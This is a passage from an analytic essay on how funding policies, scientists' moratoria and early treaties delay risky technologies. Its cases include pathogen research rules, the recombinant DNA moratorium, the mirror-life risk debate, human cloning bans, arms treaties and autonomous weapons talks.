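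By December 2026 the new policy had replaced the 2024 rules, but agencies still had until mid-January to finish their detailed guidance. The 2025 suspension stays in place until they issue it and set up the review bodies. Research that poses only a possible risk can therefore go unfunded for longer than the policy intends, because nobody can approve it yet.

The policy also covers research that the government doesn't fund. Universities that receive federal money for the life sciences must look for dangerous work on their premises that others fund, and report it every year. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its federal life sciences money for up to five years. A private donor would have to offer a large university a lot of money to take that risk. Bush's stem cell policy had no comparable threat, and universities could accept private money for work it barred from federal funding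 as long as they kept that work separate.

Institutions that take no federal money are only "strongly encouraged" to follow the rules, though they may lose future grants if they don't. The government acknowledges that it would need further legislation to stop privately funded work altogether. It has no authority over laboratories that other governments fund.

The broad definition is also a problem because scientists now have to judge what an experiment might produce and how bad the consequences could be, whereas earlier rules relied partly on lists of pathogens. With such heavy penalties, a cautious university may give up harmless research that resembles the forbidden kind. The policy would then fail to separate dangerous research from work that people want.

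### How the delays compare

| Money withheld | Delay achieved | What limited it |
|---|---|---|
| Supersonic airliner, 1971 | More than 50 years without an American one, but none for the first supersonic passengers | Britain and France paid for Concorde |
| Embryonic stem cells, 2001 | Roughly one to two and a half years of American output | Other money at elite universities, and foreign partners |
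| Altered pathogens, 2014 to 2017 | About three years at most for 11 projects | Exceptions, foreign laboratories and the end of the pause |
| DEEP VZN, 2023 | Unknown | Other virus-discovery programmes |
| Altered pathogens, from 2025 | At least 14 months for suspended projects | Private and foreign funders, and possibly a later president |

The airliner's figure is by far the largest and the hardest to attribute to the policy. The aircraft would have lost money, so a later Congress or the airlines might well have abandoned it anyway, and the ban on supersonic flight over land was in force for nearly all of those years. The stem cell figure is much smaller, but it is the only one based on a proper comparison.

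The size of the smallest useful contribution seems to explain much of the difference. A donor with a few million dollars could keep a stem cell laboratory open, while the airliner needed hundreds of millions more before it could carry paying passengers. Pathogen research falls in between. One project costs little by those standards, but it needs a high-containment laboratory, and the 2026 policy covers federal money for building and renovating such laboratories as well as for the experiments.

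Politics also limited how long several of these delays could last. President Obama lifted Bush's stem cell restrictions in 2009, and officials must review the pathogen policy at least every four years. A delay of decades requires successive governments to keep refusing funding. They are more likely to do so when refusing saves money and disappoints few people, as with the airliner after 1971, than when patients' groups are asking for a cure.

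A government that withholds money can also lose oversight of the research. A scientist with a federal grant has to describe the experiments, accept inspections and report accidents. If a private or foreign funder takes over, the same experiments may continue with less supervision. For stem cells this was mainly an ethical concern, but with a contagious pathogen, a small amount of research done carelessly could be more dangerous than a larger amount done well.

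## Moratoria by scientists and funders: recombinant DNA and mirror life

Scientists sometimes stop a line of research before any government acts. They can't fine or imprison a colleague who carries on, but they control much of what a researcher needs, because they review grant applications, referee papers, and decide whom to hire and work with.

Funders can refuse to pay for the work, or give money on condition that a laboratory avoids it. Journals can refuse to publish the results, but they usually receive papers only after the experiment is over, so a refusal mainly serves as a warning to later teams. Disapproval from colleagues can start as soon as someone mentions the idea. It also discouraged research on solar geoengineering for years.

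This pressure is most effective when few laboratories can do the work. Suppose ten groups could carry out a project, and each has a 5 per cent chance of starting it in any year. On average, somebody will start after about two and a half years. If nine of the ten agree to hold off, the average wait rises to 20 years. But if better tools later let a hundred groups do it and 90 per cent agree to hold off, the other ten bring the average wait back to about two and a half years.

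Early on, fewer people also have careers or companies that depend on the work. The pressure only affects people who need other scientists' approval. A company with its own money can do without grants and papers, and a secret military laboratory doesn't want to publish anyway.

### The recombinant DNA moratorium

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a common gut bacterium. Other scientists worried that the bacteria might escape and infect people, so Berg postponed the experiment. In 1973 Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen found a much easier way to join DNA from different organisms and copy it in bacteria. Many laboratories would soon be able to make such recombinant DNA.

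In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues, including Boyer and Cohen, published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and the other would copy DNA from animal viruses in bacteria. The letter had no legal force, but researchers seem to have complied. The signers were among those best able to do the experiments, so they were giving up opportunities of their own.

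About 150 people, mostly molecular biologists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They agreed that recombinant DNA research should continue under strict guidelines, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* (2025). Scientists would match their precautions to the danger by using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory and doing riskier work in more secure laboratories. A few experiments remained off limits.

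The original halt lasted about seven months. Detailed American rules took until June 1976, when NIH sorted experiments by risk and linked each category to a level of laboratory safety, according to Ornes (2026) in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*.

By then recombinant DNA had commercial value. Boyer had co-founded Genentech in April 1976 to make medicines with the technique, and in 1978 Genentech and its partners produced human insulin in bacteria. They had built the gene from chemicals, which exempted them from the strictest rules. A rival team from Harvard wanted to use DNA copied from human cells, so it had to take its experiment to a high-security military laboratory in Britain, where the experiment failed.

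The NIH rules bound only researchers at institutions that took NIH money, although companies generally said they would follow them. NIH began to relax the rules in 1978 and had dropped most of the strict ones by the early 1980s. The feared accidents had not happened, and universities and investors now had a lot to gain from the work. It is hard to tell how much each contributed to the relaxation.

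Scientists paused recombinant DNA research only briefly, to write safety rules, and expected to resume afterward. The research was cheap, and many people wanted the results. Similarly, influenza researchers agreed in 2012 to stop certain bird flu experiments for 60 days, and resumed after about a year. The recombinant DNA moratorium is often cited as proof that scientists can restrain themselves, but we can learn little from either case about whether a voluntary halt could last for decades.

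### What Asilomar left out

The historian Luis Campos told Ornes that people remember Asilomar too fondly, and that it was "incredibly messy and human". Nobel laureates argued on both sides. By Campos's account, the participants began writing guidelines only after lawyers raised the issue of liability, and they barely discussed the people the technology would affect. Some of those people soon demanded a say, and in 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for several months while a panel of residents examined them.

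The organisers had also kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda. This made agreement easier, since the participants were experts on laboratory safety and had only a few days. But Soviet scientists attended the meeting while their government was setting up a secret weapons programme that would use genetic engineering, and guidelines for open laboratories had no effect on that programme.

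### How mirror life went from exciting to forbidden

Many of the molecules in living things have two possible mirror-image forms, called left-handed and right-handed. Like a pair of gloves, the two forms have the same parts but can't replace each other. Natural DNA is right-handed, while natural proteins are made of left-handed building blocks. Chemists can make many of these molecules in the opposite form. A mirror organism would consist entirely of reversed molecules, and nobody has made one.

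Chemists at Purdue University warned in 1992 that natural life would have no defence against a mirror organism, but the idea seemed too remote for other scientists to worry about. In February 2019 about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met to suggest ambitious projects for the US National Science Foundation, and settled on mirror bacteria. John Glass, who builds synthetic cells at the J. Craig Venter Institute, told Ornes that everyone there thought the idea was cool, and that no immunologist was in the room. The foundation then awarded two grants worth nearly $4 million. Public funders in China and Europe supported related work.

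Around the same time, Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving) was paying the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt to study biological risks, including this one. In 2022 Esvelt described the danger to David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, hoping to hear that he was wrong. Relman then asked leading ecologists, microbiologists and immunologists to find a flaw, and none could. A growing group spent late 2023 and early 2024 trying to disprove the hypothesis that mirror cells would threaten humanity's existence. Its members included Kate Adamala, who had shared one of the 2019 grants. Glass came to fear that 20 years of work might have helped make a catastrophe possible.

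In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) that mirror bacteria might spread through the environment and cause fatal infections in people, animals and plants. They published a 299-page technical report alongside it. Much of the immune system recognises germs by the shape of their molecules, which is reversed in mirror bacteria, so it might fail to notice them or respond too weakly. The viruses and many of the microbes that kill ordinary bacteria would have the same difficulty. The group could not rule out that a substantial fraction of species would be affected.

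Adamala and colleagues did not think anyone could reliably contain the danger. Laboratories have accidents, and someone could remove any safeguard built into the organism. Drugs might protect some people, but nobody could treat every forest and ocean. The researchers concluded that nobody should create mirror organisms without compelling evidence of their safety, and asked funders not to fund such work.

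The group wanted no new restrictions on most research into mirror molecules. These molecules can't reproduce, and because the body breaks them down slowly, they could be used in longer-lasting drugs. Chemists can make them without a mirror organism, so the group saw little benefit in creating one.

### The estimates of cost and time

The 2024 paper estimated that mirror life was at least a decade away. *Mirror life* (2025), a set of slides that the group presented in April 2025, estimated 15 to 30 years by default, or more than ten years with a dedicated effort costing $500 million to $1 billion. In November 2026, *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) still gave a range of ten to 30 years.

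The slides and the Congressional Research Service both compare the effort to the Human Genome Project, but the Service puts that project's cost at nearly $3.8 billion. The lower range is close to the cost of the first genome sequence alone. Both figures are based on comparisons with another project rather than on a costed plan. All these estimates come from the group that raised the alarm or from people relying on its work.

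If the price is $500 million and falls by 20 per cent a year, then in about 22 years grants the size of the 2019 awards could pay for the whole project, but nobody knows how fast it will actually fall. *Mirror Life*, a March 2026 brief by the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, warns that continued progress could lower the cost and so allow a wider range of people to try.

### Meetings, pledges and official reports

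In February 2025, scientists marked the fiftieth anniversary of Asilomar with a conference called the Spirit of Asilomar. Participants signed an appeal that nobody should create mirror life unless future research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks (Ireland 2026, *Danger in the mirror*). Later that year, more than 150 experts met at the Institut Pasteur in Paris, according to Particle News' *Scientists renew push to ban mirror life research after new warning*, and others met in Manchester.

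Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that Germany's Central Committee on Biological Safety independently reviewed the 2024 analysis and supported its main findings. This review deserves more weight than another meeting arranged by people already worried about mirror life. GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), an account of a session at the World Health Organization, notes that mainstream public agencies funded the early science, while philanthropies concerned with existential risk have been associated with the campaign against it. The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a non-profit that grew out of the 2024 group, has funders including Coefficient Giving and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation.

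The fund also asked the US National Academies to hold a workshop, which took place in September 2025. Speakers disagreed more than the appeal suggests. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) records their views that mirror molecules offer large benefits and few risks, that significant evidence about the threat is missing, and that it was too early to choose measures to reduce it.

Funders have made the clearest commitments. The Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy have said they will not fund research aimed at creating mirror organisms, and the US funding policy of July 2026 treats making them as dangerous research. The British funding agency UKRI only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. Most publicly reported refusals to support this work have come from funders, but journals could add to the pressure by announcing in advance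 that they would reject it.

International bodies have mostly given advice. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium, and the UN board called for a global forum to agree on red lines. The World Health Organization published a *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life*. In February 2026 Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Ireland it was disappointing that major scientific bodies had not yet imposed even a narrow moratorium. According to Society Speaks' *Mirror Biology Research* (2026), a RAND paper of August 2026 still found no concerted effort to govern the field. The National University of Singapore planned another international meeting for autumn 2026.

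### Scoring mirror life

| Criterion | Score in late 2026 | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Private return | Low | A drug company finds a use that chemistry can't match, or a military comes to believe it could control a weapon |
| Cost | High | Progress in neighbouring fields |
| Number of actors | Very small | Falling costs, or secret work |
| Separability | Good for whole organisms, poor for some components | Agreement on which components to restrict |

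Prestige used to be the main private return from making a mirror cell, which Adamala told The New York Times (2024) would have been "a second tree of life". The warning has probably replaced much of that prestige with disgrace, at least among scientists who accept it. Commercial motives are weak for now because there are other ways to make the molecules that mirror organisms would produce. But in Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*, Glass imagines a future drug company promising that its mirror organisms are perfectly safe because it will keep them contained.

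The number of actors is harder to establish. In July 2026, Ireland reported in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that no research groups were known to be working on mirror organisms. That same month, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues noted in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* that some laboratories had stated the goal of building a mirror cell. Both can be true if those laboratories have since given up the goal or never started. Even if one or two continue, that is far fewer than the many laboratories that could work with recombinant DNA soon after Asilomar.

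Mirror life is a much better candidate for delay than recombinant DNA was in the 1970s, especially because it offers less private return, but the warning has not yet produced a measurable delay. The work it stopped was in its early stages, and the 2019 grants amounted to less than 1 per cent of the lowest cost estimate. Research in neighbouring fields continues because it has other uses, and it will keep making a mirror organism cheaper to build. The pledges are more likely to matter in 15 years, when a modest grant might otherwise pay for the final steps.

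### Whether the alarm is premature

Ting Zhu, who makes mirror molecules at Westlake University in China, told Ornes that mirror organisms are far beyond present-day science and that speculation should not guide decisions. Andy Ellington, a biotechnologist at the University of Texas, ranked them at about number 382 on a list of possible harms to humanity. Other critics point out that some natural sugars occur in both mirror-image forms, including on germs, and that the immune system can recognise both.

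The point about sugars is serious because it challenges the biology behind the warning. Timothy Hand, an immunologist at the University of Pittsburgh, had a similar doubt at first, since the body can make antibodies against almost any shape. He became worried after looking at the earlier steps, in which immune cells detect an invader with receptors that are also left- or right-handed. If those cells don't respond, the body may never make the antibodies.

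Researchers can test parts of this argument safely by exposing immune cells to mirror molecules that can't reproduce. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience has listed such experiments. Its computer simulations suggest few existing antibiotics would work on mirror bacteria, but Fady thinks the immune question is more important to check next. Esvelt thinks nobody has yet seriously challenged the basic hypothesis, and that the main uncertainty is which kind of mirror bacterium would be worst.

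The objection that mirror life is still far off is weaker. If it is 30 years away, pledging not to create it requires giving up almost nothing today, and waiting for clearer signs of danger could be fatal. Kalra and colleagues argue that there are few reliable warning signs, and that containment might become impossible as soon as an experiment succeeds.

### Where to draw the line

Nearly everyone in the debate accepts a rule against building a whole mirror organism, but they disagree about the mirror ribosome, a mirror-image version of the machinery cells use to make proteins. Adamala would stop work before anyone makes a mirror ribosome, because having one would bring a mirror organism much closer. Zhu wants to develop it because it might produce useful drugs more efficiently than chemistry can, and sees a fundamental gap between it and a living thing. Even Ellington, who ranks the danger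 so low, suggested at the National Academies workshop that the mirror ribosome might be a red line.

Banning the mirror ribosome would mean losing real benefits, unlike banning the organism, and companies could come to depend on it if researchers develop it before a ban. Fady told Ireland that an exception might be acceptable if nobody ever put a mirror ribosome into a cell. That would preserve the benefits, but safety would then depend on a promise instead of a technical barrier. A prudent compromise would be to delay the mirror ribosome until the immune experiments are done, since researchers can do them without one and the results might show that the danger is much smaller than the group fears.

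The National Academies' *Supporting Responsible Innovation of Synthetic Cells* (2026) treats mirror biochemistry as a grey area next to research on cells built from scratch, which has many proposed uses in medicine and farming. Broad rules on mirror life could therefore affect scientists who have no interest in it.

### Publicity as a hazard

People who are warned about a dangerous technology also learn that it might be possible. The geneticist George Church, who signed the 2024 paper, has said that a "sufficiently mischievous" person could already start from published work. Kalra and colleagues also worry that a state might decide that mirror life would make a controllable weapon, or fear that a rival thinks so. Information about the American radiological programme encouraged the Soviet one in a similar way.

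Staying silent about the risk was also dangerous, because in 2019 the people best able to create mirror bacteria were trying to do so with public money, unaware of the risk. Several of them stopped because of the warning, and nobody could have persuaded funders around the world in secret. The essay *Biological risk from the mirror world* argues that people can avoid the threat only if they all know about it.

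Now is a good time to publicise the danger of mirror life. The work costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so a lone fanatic who reads the warning can do little with it, while the experts who read it can do a lot. As costs fall, the information will become more useful to such a fanatic, and nobody will be able to withdraw it. That is a reason to explain the danger in general terms and leave out details that would help someone build the organism. Publicity can also encourage protective work. In November 2026 Nield, in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity*, reported on a possible way to detect mirror life, which would be useful if prevention failed.

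### People who don't need approval

A moratorium does little to stop a government weapons laboratory, a rich believer or a company that rejects the warning. The high cost excludes most of them for now. Three scientists at Chinese institutions signed the 2024 paper, though Ting Zhu did not. But scientists who agree on a moratorium can't inspect a secret laboratory. At the Geneva session that GESDA described, someone asked how other countries could hold the states capable of the research to account if only about a dozen could afford it. The panellists pointed to the treaty that phased out ozone-destroying chemicals, which countries complied with largely because they all benefited.

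Mirror bacteria would endanger the country that made them as well as its enemies, so a government that believes the warning has a strong reason of its own not to make them. The risk comes from governments that doubt the warning or think their rivals do. Kalra and colleagues therefore advise the United States to commit publicly to never developing mirror life, even if it suspects another country of doing so, and to share its risk assessments with China. They also want work on laws and treaties to start now, because both take years.

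## Banning a technology before anyone wants it

A treaty against mirror life would ban something that no company sells and no army has asked for. Governments have passed laws and treaties like this before, and they find it easier than restricting a product already in use because no business depends on the technology yet. Chemical companies can hire lobbyists and warn of lost jobs, but in 1997 there was no human cloning industry to oppose a ban. Politicians could therefore reassure worried voters by voting against cloning, and almost nobody would be annoyed.

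Similarly, an army that doesn't have a weapon and doesn't expect to want it gives up nothing by renouncing it. In return, it gets some assurance that its rivals won't build one either.

If nobody would have built a technology anyway, banning it causes no delay, even if everyone obeys. The ban matters only if someone wants the technology later. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that a government will want it within 30 years, and that a ban already in force would then delay that government by ten years. The expected delay is two years. But once a government wants the technology, the ban faces the same pressure that its supporters avoided by acting early. Whether the ban holds depends partly on whether anyone can detect a breach and how easily a country can leave.

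### Laws against cloning people

In February 1997, news broke that Scottish researchers had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult sheep's cell. The law professor Henry Greely recalls in *Human reproductive cloning* (2020) that governments rushed to ban human cloning or to say they already had. By 2007, more than 50 countries had passed bans, according to Live Science's *Ban Cloning or Prepare for Consequences*. Britain's 2001 ban carried a sentence of up to ten years in prison.

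The United States was not among them. A congressman proposed a ban within days of the news about Dolly, but Congress passed none of the bills that followed, according to *Part Four*, The New Atlantis' history of American cloning policy. The bills stalled over research cloning, as the Center for Public Integrity's *Special report* explains. In research cloning, scientists make a cloned embryo to obtain stem cells and never place it in a womb.

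The same dispute defeated a treaty (Langlois 2017, *The global governance of human cloning*). In 2001 France and Germany asked the United Nations for a binding ban on reproductive cloning (cloning to produce a baby). Some governments feared that banning only reproductive cloning would imply approval of research cloning. Others wanted research cloning and could not accept a ban on both. After four years the General Assembly settled for a non-binding declaration, passed by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions. A working group at UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, recommended a treaty in 2008, then reversed its position in 2009 and again in 2010. UNESCO dropped the matter in 2011, by which time even Germany opposed a new treaty.

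Governments broadly opposed cloned babies but failed to agree on a treaty against them, because the subject was linked to research that some of them wanted. National laws avoided this problem because each country could decide for itself. *Variations and voids*, a survey of the laws as they stood in 2004, lists Canada as banning both kinds of cloning and Belgium as banning only the reproductive kind.

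### Whether the cloning laws made a difference

In 2007 United Nations University's *Expect birth of first human clone soon, says UNU report* urged countries to agree on a ban or prepare to protect the rights of clones. Nearly two decades later there was still no human clone (Lin 2026, *Legal, ethical and moral dilemma of human cloning*).

Sandberg thinks the restrictions succeeded simply because very few people wanted the technology. Countries without cloning laws provide a rough check on this, because cloners could have moved there if laws elsewhere had been holding back strong demand. In 2007, 140 UN member states had no such laws, according to Progress Educational Trust's *UN report calls for worldwide ban on human cloning*.

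One group, the Raëlian religious movement, ran a cloning laboratory in West Virginia until the US Food and Drug Administration stopped it, and then moved its company to the Bahamas. The group announced the birth of a cloned baby in 2002 and had claimed 14 by 2004, but it never allowed independent tests of the babies, and few people believed it. No credible report of a cloned baby has come from any other country, with or without a law against cloning.

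Greely finds the absence of human clones harder to explain than Sandberg does. Scientists cloned human embryos in 2013, and a Chinese team reported the first cloned monkeys in 2018. Some people presumably still want clones, including bereaved parents and billionaires who hope to live forever. Greely calls the absence a real mystery and invites readers to solve it.

Part of the answer may be that people who want a clone are rarely able to make one themselves. The Chinese team needed about 80 cloned embryos to get six pregnancies and two live births. A doctor who tried this on women could expect many failed pregnancies and perhaps sick babies, and would risk disgrace even where no law applied. Scientists also lost much of their medical reason to improve embryo cloning in 2007, when they learned to turn ordinary human skin cells into cells very like embryonic stem cells without using eggs.

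The laws probably added a little to these deterrents, mainly in the rich countries where most of the skilled laboratories are. They are unlikely to have delayed the first human clone by much.

Bans on human cloning may matter more in future. Futurism's *Meat Space* relays an MIT Technology Review report that the founders of R3 Bio, a start-up working on animal "organ sacks", privately hope to create "brainless clones" of the human body. The company categorically denies this, according to Silicon Canals' *Silicon Valley startup backed by Tim Draper pitches growing brainless human clones*. Far more people need a replacement organ than want a cloned child, so a workable way to grow organs in such clones could create demand for cloning. Existing laws may not fit this use well. Langlois points out that most of them refer to the technique that produced Dolly and do not cover newer ones.

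### Four treaties

The Seabed Treaty of 1971 bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction from the ocean floor more than 12 nautical miles from the coast. The United States and the Soviet Union drafted it together. Both already had nuclear missiles on submarines, which are harder to find than a launcher fixed to the seabed. The treaty did not restrict submarines, so the two countries gave up only an inferior way of basing missiles at sea.

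The Environmental Modification Convention of 1977 followed an American attempt to use weather in war. From 1967 to 1972, American aircraft seeded clouds over South-East Asia, hoping that extra rain would turn enemy supply routes to mud. Sandberg notes that the technique was limited and unreliable. The convention bans hostile changes to the environment if their effects are widespread, long-lasting or severe, but allows research and peaceful weather modification. Nobody has yet developed weather modification that an army would find useful, so armies have had little reason to break the ban.

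Mining Antarctica attracted more interest. Governments spent most of the 1980s negotiating a system of mining licences and adopted one in 1988, but Australia and France refused to ratify it. In 1991 the same group of governments agreed to ban all mineral activity there except scientific research. No company was mining in Antarctica at the time, and digging through the ice would have cost far more than opening a mine elsewhere. The United States still insisted on a way to leave the ban if circumstances changed.

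The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers came closest to stopping a weapon that armies wanted. A Chinese manufacturer had offered one for sale at an arms fair that year, and the US Army was about to buy its own but cancelled the purchase around the time of the negotiations. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which Sandberg quotes, said that production and proliferation had "appeared imminent". It said this was the first time since 1868, when states outlawed exploding bullets, that states had banned a weapon of military interest before any army used it in battle.

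Even this protocol let armies keep most of what they wanted, because it bans only lasers designed to blind people permanently. Armies may still use lasers that dazzle soldiers temporarily or destroy the sensors on a tank, and Sandberg thinks these may partly circumvent the ban.

The table compares the four agreements with the Biological Weapons Convention, which had the worst record.

| Agreement | Check on compliance | Exit terms | Record |
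|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons on the seabed, 1971 | Members may watch each other's activities at sea and complain to the UN Security Council | Three months' notice, if extraordinary events threaten a country's supreme interests | No known breach |
| Environmental modification, 1977 | A committee of experts can examine a complaint, and the Security Council can investigate | No exit clause | No known breach |
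| Mining in Antarctica, 1991 | Any voting member may inspect any station | Until 2048, changes need every voting member's consent; after that, a review could open a way out | No commercial mining, though Russian surveys have raised suspicion |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | None | One year's notice, but a country at war stays bound until the war ends | No known use in battle |
| Biological weapons, 1972 | Members may complain to the Security Council | Three months' notice, on the same grounds as for the seabed | The Soviet Union broke it for years |

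The absence of known breaches is only modest evidence that the treaties work, because a country could test a blinding laser indoors without anyone noticing. The Antarctic record is stronger evidence, because inspectors can visit and a mine is very hard to hide. But all four treaties have been easy to keep so far, since the banned activity has remained unattractive or a permitted alternative has been nearly as good. If minerals become much scarcer or the ice retreats, the Antarctic ban will be harder to keep, possibly around the time when its exit terms loosen.

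### The Biological Weapons Convention

On paper, the Biological Weapons Convention is stricter than the rules on lasers and the environment, which mainly restrict use. It bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. It also seemed to fit the pattern of an easy early ban. President Nixon had ended the American offensive programme in 1969, partly because the United States had nuclear weapons and saw little need for biological ones.

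The Soviet Union helped to draft the Biological Weapons Convention and signed it in 1972. Over the next few years it set up the largest biological weapons programme in history. Tens of thousands of people worked on it, many of them for Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to make civilian medicines. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat. Western governments were suspicious, but they had no right to inspect the plant, and a complaint would have gone to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted to the programme only in 1992.

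The convention had been easy to agree because governments thought biological weapons were not worth having, but that view changed soon after the negotiations ended, at least in Moscow. In 1973, the year after the convention opened for signature, Boyer and Cohen found an easy way to copy foreign DNA in bacteria. Soviet scientists persuaded their leaders that genetic engineering could produce much better weapons, such as germs that resist antibiotics. Soviet officials also seem to have doubted that the Americans had stopped.

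Better verification might have exposed the programme, but it would have been difficult because a factory can use the same tanks to grow bacteria for a vaccine or for a bomb. Sandberg contrasts this with the chemical weapons treaty, which has a fairly effective enforcement organisation. Some states have still acquired and used chemical weapons, but the weapons could be far more widespread than they are.

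Sandberg thinks the taboo against biological weapons is also reducing their spread, for now. That is plausible, since most countries have never tried to build them and the Soviet Union had to hide its work. But for some technologies, one secret programme may be enough to cause a global catastrophe. An unverified ban also puts countries that comply at a disadvantage against any that cheat.

Attempts to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention came too late. In 2001, after more than six years of negotiations, the United States rejected a draft system of declarations and inspections. It argued that inspectors would miss determined cheats and would expose the secrets of its biodefence work and biotechnology companies. When the convention was opened for signature in 1972, the modern biotechnology industry did not exist, so inspectors would have had fewer commercial secrets to expose.

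### Autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons find and attack targets with little or no human oversight, and several armies already want them. On 21 November 2026, after a week of talks in Geneva, governments agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord on these weapons by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). They did not promise to make it binding. About 100 countries wanted binding rules on a short timetable, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026).

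The talks had already lasted more than ten years. Before the November meeting, Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed starting negotiations on a rulebook, but the proposal failed. The meeting's Swiss chair still called the outcome a significant achievement. Activists say that armed drones able to strike on their own have appeared in a few conflicts, though they are not yet widely used.

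The talks took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which also produced the ban on blinding lasers. Its 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. The same rule applied to the laser ban in 1995, so it alone cannot explain why that agreement was so much easier to reach.

An army can do without weapons that blind its enemies, but it has much more reason to want drones that can pick their own targets. These drones keep working when the enemy jams their radio links, and they may let one soldier do the work of several. A country that gives them up while its rivals don't could lose battles.

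Autonomous weapons are also harder to define. The laser protocol covers one narrow kind of device, whereas weapons have many degrees of autonomy. Some air defence systems, for example, have long been able to fire at incoming missiles by themselves. Even governments that favour a ban would have to agree on how much human control is enough. Demand is therefore only part of the explanation, although it gives the large military powers a reason to dispute every definition.

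Some observers want to move the talks outside the convention, where a few states could not block them. Governments banned anti-personnel landmines this way in 1997, and the United States, Russia and China never joined. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might stigmatise them and discourage their use. It would probably not delay their development much, because the countries with the most advanced programmes would be the most likely to stay out.

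### Whether acting early is really easier

Florian Rabitz argues in *A theory of international technology regulation* (Review of International Studies) that early agreement is difficult too. Governments don't yet know what a new technology will do or how much it will be worth, so they can't tell which rules would suit them. Only a few countries can develop it, and they expect to enjoy the benefits while others bear part of the harm, so they want loose rules and everyone else wants strict ones.

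Both problems ease as knowledge and skills spread, but by then the technology has become hard to control, as in the Collingridge dilemma. Rabitz calls this difficulty lock-in. Governments therefore tend to write weak rules at first and later make them binding without changing their content much.

Rabitz illustrates the argument with two cases. Synthetic biology, the design or re-engineering of living things, is at the early stage. A few industrialised countries and China do most of the research, and governments have agreed on little beyond non-binding guidelines and decisions. The United States in particular has avoided rules that would burden its own industry.

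Nuclear power is at the late stage. Within a year of the Chernobyl disaster, governments adopted one agreement on reporting nuclear accidents and another on helping other countries deal with them. A binding safety convention followed in 1994. According to Rabitz, governments tightened the rules mostly by building on existing ones. Two cases can illustrate a theory but are too few to test it well. The claim that stronger rules would have done more good is also hard to test, because nobody can observe what would have happened under them.

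In all four treaties, governments made binding rules early. Rabitz allows for this as an exception, when all the relevant states expect a technology to do them more harm than good and so all gain from restricting it. The seabed treaty fits this exception well, since the two countries best able to break it had the least use for the weapon. The treaties also required almost no change in behaviour, even though they were legally binding.

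Low demand does not guarantee a treaty, either. The United Nations failed to agree on a treaty against reproductive cloning because of a dispute over embryo research. No country was known to have deployed radiological weapons, but the draft treaty on them failed because of a dispute over whether it should also forbid attacks on nuclear power plants.

The Biological Weapons Convention complicates the theory in another way. Rabitz expects uncertainty to prevent agreement, but in 1972 it may have helped, because governments didn't know how useful germs would soon become as weapons. The agreement proved fragile once the Soviet leadership changed its mind. Later events fit the theory better, since Rabitz argues that weak early rules can become entrenched, and the convention still has no system of inspections after more than 50 years.

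A ban on autonomous weapons faces both of Rabitz's obstacles. A few countries lead in the technology, and their armies are starting to rely on it before there are agreed rules.

Timing therefore seems to matter less than whether the countries able to develop a technology expect to gain from it. Acting early helps mainly because demand is often still low, and it helps much less if a military already sees a use for the technology. On this view, mirror life is a good candidate for an early treaty, provided governments believe the warning about it. A treaty covering only whole organisms would also avoid a dispute over mirror molecules, which drug companies may want.

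The best time to include inspections in such a treaty is before the work begins, when there are few laboratories to visit and few trade secrets to protect. But that is also when governments have the least reason to bother, because nobody seems likely to cheat.

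## When private money arrives: solar geoengineering and heritable genome editing

A technology that nobody wants to pay for is easy to hold back, but funding can appear quickly. A company may find a customer everyone else overlooked, or a billionaire may pay without expecting a return. Ten years ago solar geoengineering and heritable genome editing had almost no commercial backers, but by 2026 investors were funding both.

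### A benefit that nobody can sell

The most discussed form of solar geoengineering imitates the cooling effect of large volcanic eruptions. When Mount Pinatubo erupted in 1991, it put about 15 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, the layer of air above most of the weather. The gas formed tiny droplets that reflected sunlight, and the planet cooled by about half a degree Celsius for a year or two. Aircraft could release similar particles continually.

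Besides the direct cost of $1–10 billion a year, AI Impacts allows for indirect costs of up to about $100 billion a year, because solar geoengineering would reduce the sunlight reaching solar panels and perhaps crops. The estimated benefit is $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century. Even the lowest estimate of the benefit is about nine times the highest total cost.

A company selling solar geoengineering couldn't cool France without also cooling Germany, so Germans who refused to pay would get the same cooling as French subscribers. Unless a government paid on everyone's behalf, the company would capture almost none of the cooling's value.

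### The taboo among climate scientists

For a long time scientists hardly discussed solar geoengineering. Jessica Wan, a climate scientist at the Scripps Institution of Oceanography, calls it "pretty taboo" in O'Callaghan's *'It's extremely controversial'* (2026), because people thought it would discourage countries from cutting emissions. Before 2006, according to AI Impacts, researchers published one or two papers a year on geoengineering. That year Paul Crutzen, who had won a Nobel Prize for work on the ozone layer, published an essay arguing for research. By 2009 researchers were publishing more than 50 papers a year.

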